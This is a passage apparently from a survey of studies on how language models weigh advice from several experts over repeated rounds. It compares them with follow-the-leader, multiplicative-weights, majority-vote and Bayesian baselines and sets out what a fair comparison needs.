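| Advice with reliability estimates | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Questions on which the last version used advice | 90% | 76% | 21% |

Majority voting among the advisers quickly got worse as misleading answers became dominant. Feng and colleagues did not report results for FTL or MW in this test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a simpler record would have achieved.

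### What a fair comparison needs

"MW" specifies a single baseline only when researchers state its learning rate, η. In their comparison with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B, Anand and colleagues drew η at random between 0.05 and 0.5 for each sequence. Over that range, the regret bound for Hedge with four experts and 100 rounds varies from 8.3 to 28.4.

Standard formulas give different learning rates for MW. The bound in the section on multiplicative weights is lowest at √(8 ln N/T), the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives √(2 ln N/T) from a looser bound, and the accuracies at the start of this section used √(ln N/T). With four experts and 100 rounds, an expert with ten more mistakes than the leader has 4%, 19% or 31% of the leader's weight, respectively. In the hidden-expert experiment, MW had a regret of 1.39 at the ideal rate and 8.52 at √(ln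 N/T), while FTL, which has no learning rate to tune, had 2.27. A model could therefore do better than MW at √(ln N/T) and still do worse than FTL.

Ties need a stated rule too, especially with an even number of experts. In a typical anti-signal pool, the four experts split two against two in about 41% of rounds, so majority vote decides a large share of rounds by coin toss. For FTL, Anand and colleagues pick one of the tied leaders at random, while Ballarin and colleagues divide the weight equally among them, which can lower the squared-error loss.

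FTL and a Bayesian learner should be used as baselines alongside MW because each can expose a different weakness. A model that keeps a tally but loses to FTL isn't using its tally well. Comparison with a Bayesian learner can show that a model that matches MW is still missing most of the available information, as DeepSeek-V3 was in the anti-signal regime. If a vote could beat every single expert, the best committee is also a useful benchmark, and Liu and Etesami measure regret against it.

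Lower regret can come with lower accuracy, so a study should report both. With notes and the abstract wording, DeepSeek-V3 had a regret of 5.0 in the anti-signal regime and 7.6 in the stratified one, but it was right only about 60% of the time in the anti-signal regime, compared with about 87% in the stratified one. In Chu and Huang's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the best option more often than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but its regret was three times as high because its mistakes were more severe.

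Finally, the regimes should not all favour the same rule. Majority vote came last of the three baselines in all three regimes above, and none of those regimes makes the lead change every round, which would hurt FTL. A model that had only learned to copy the current leader would do well in the stratified regime, but it would do worse than majority vote if the experts were independent and equally good.
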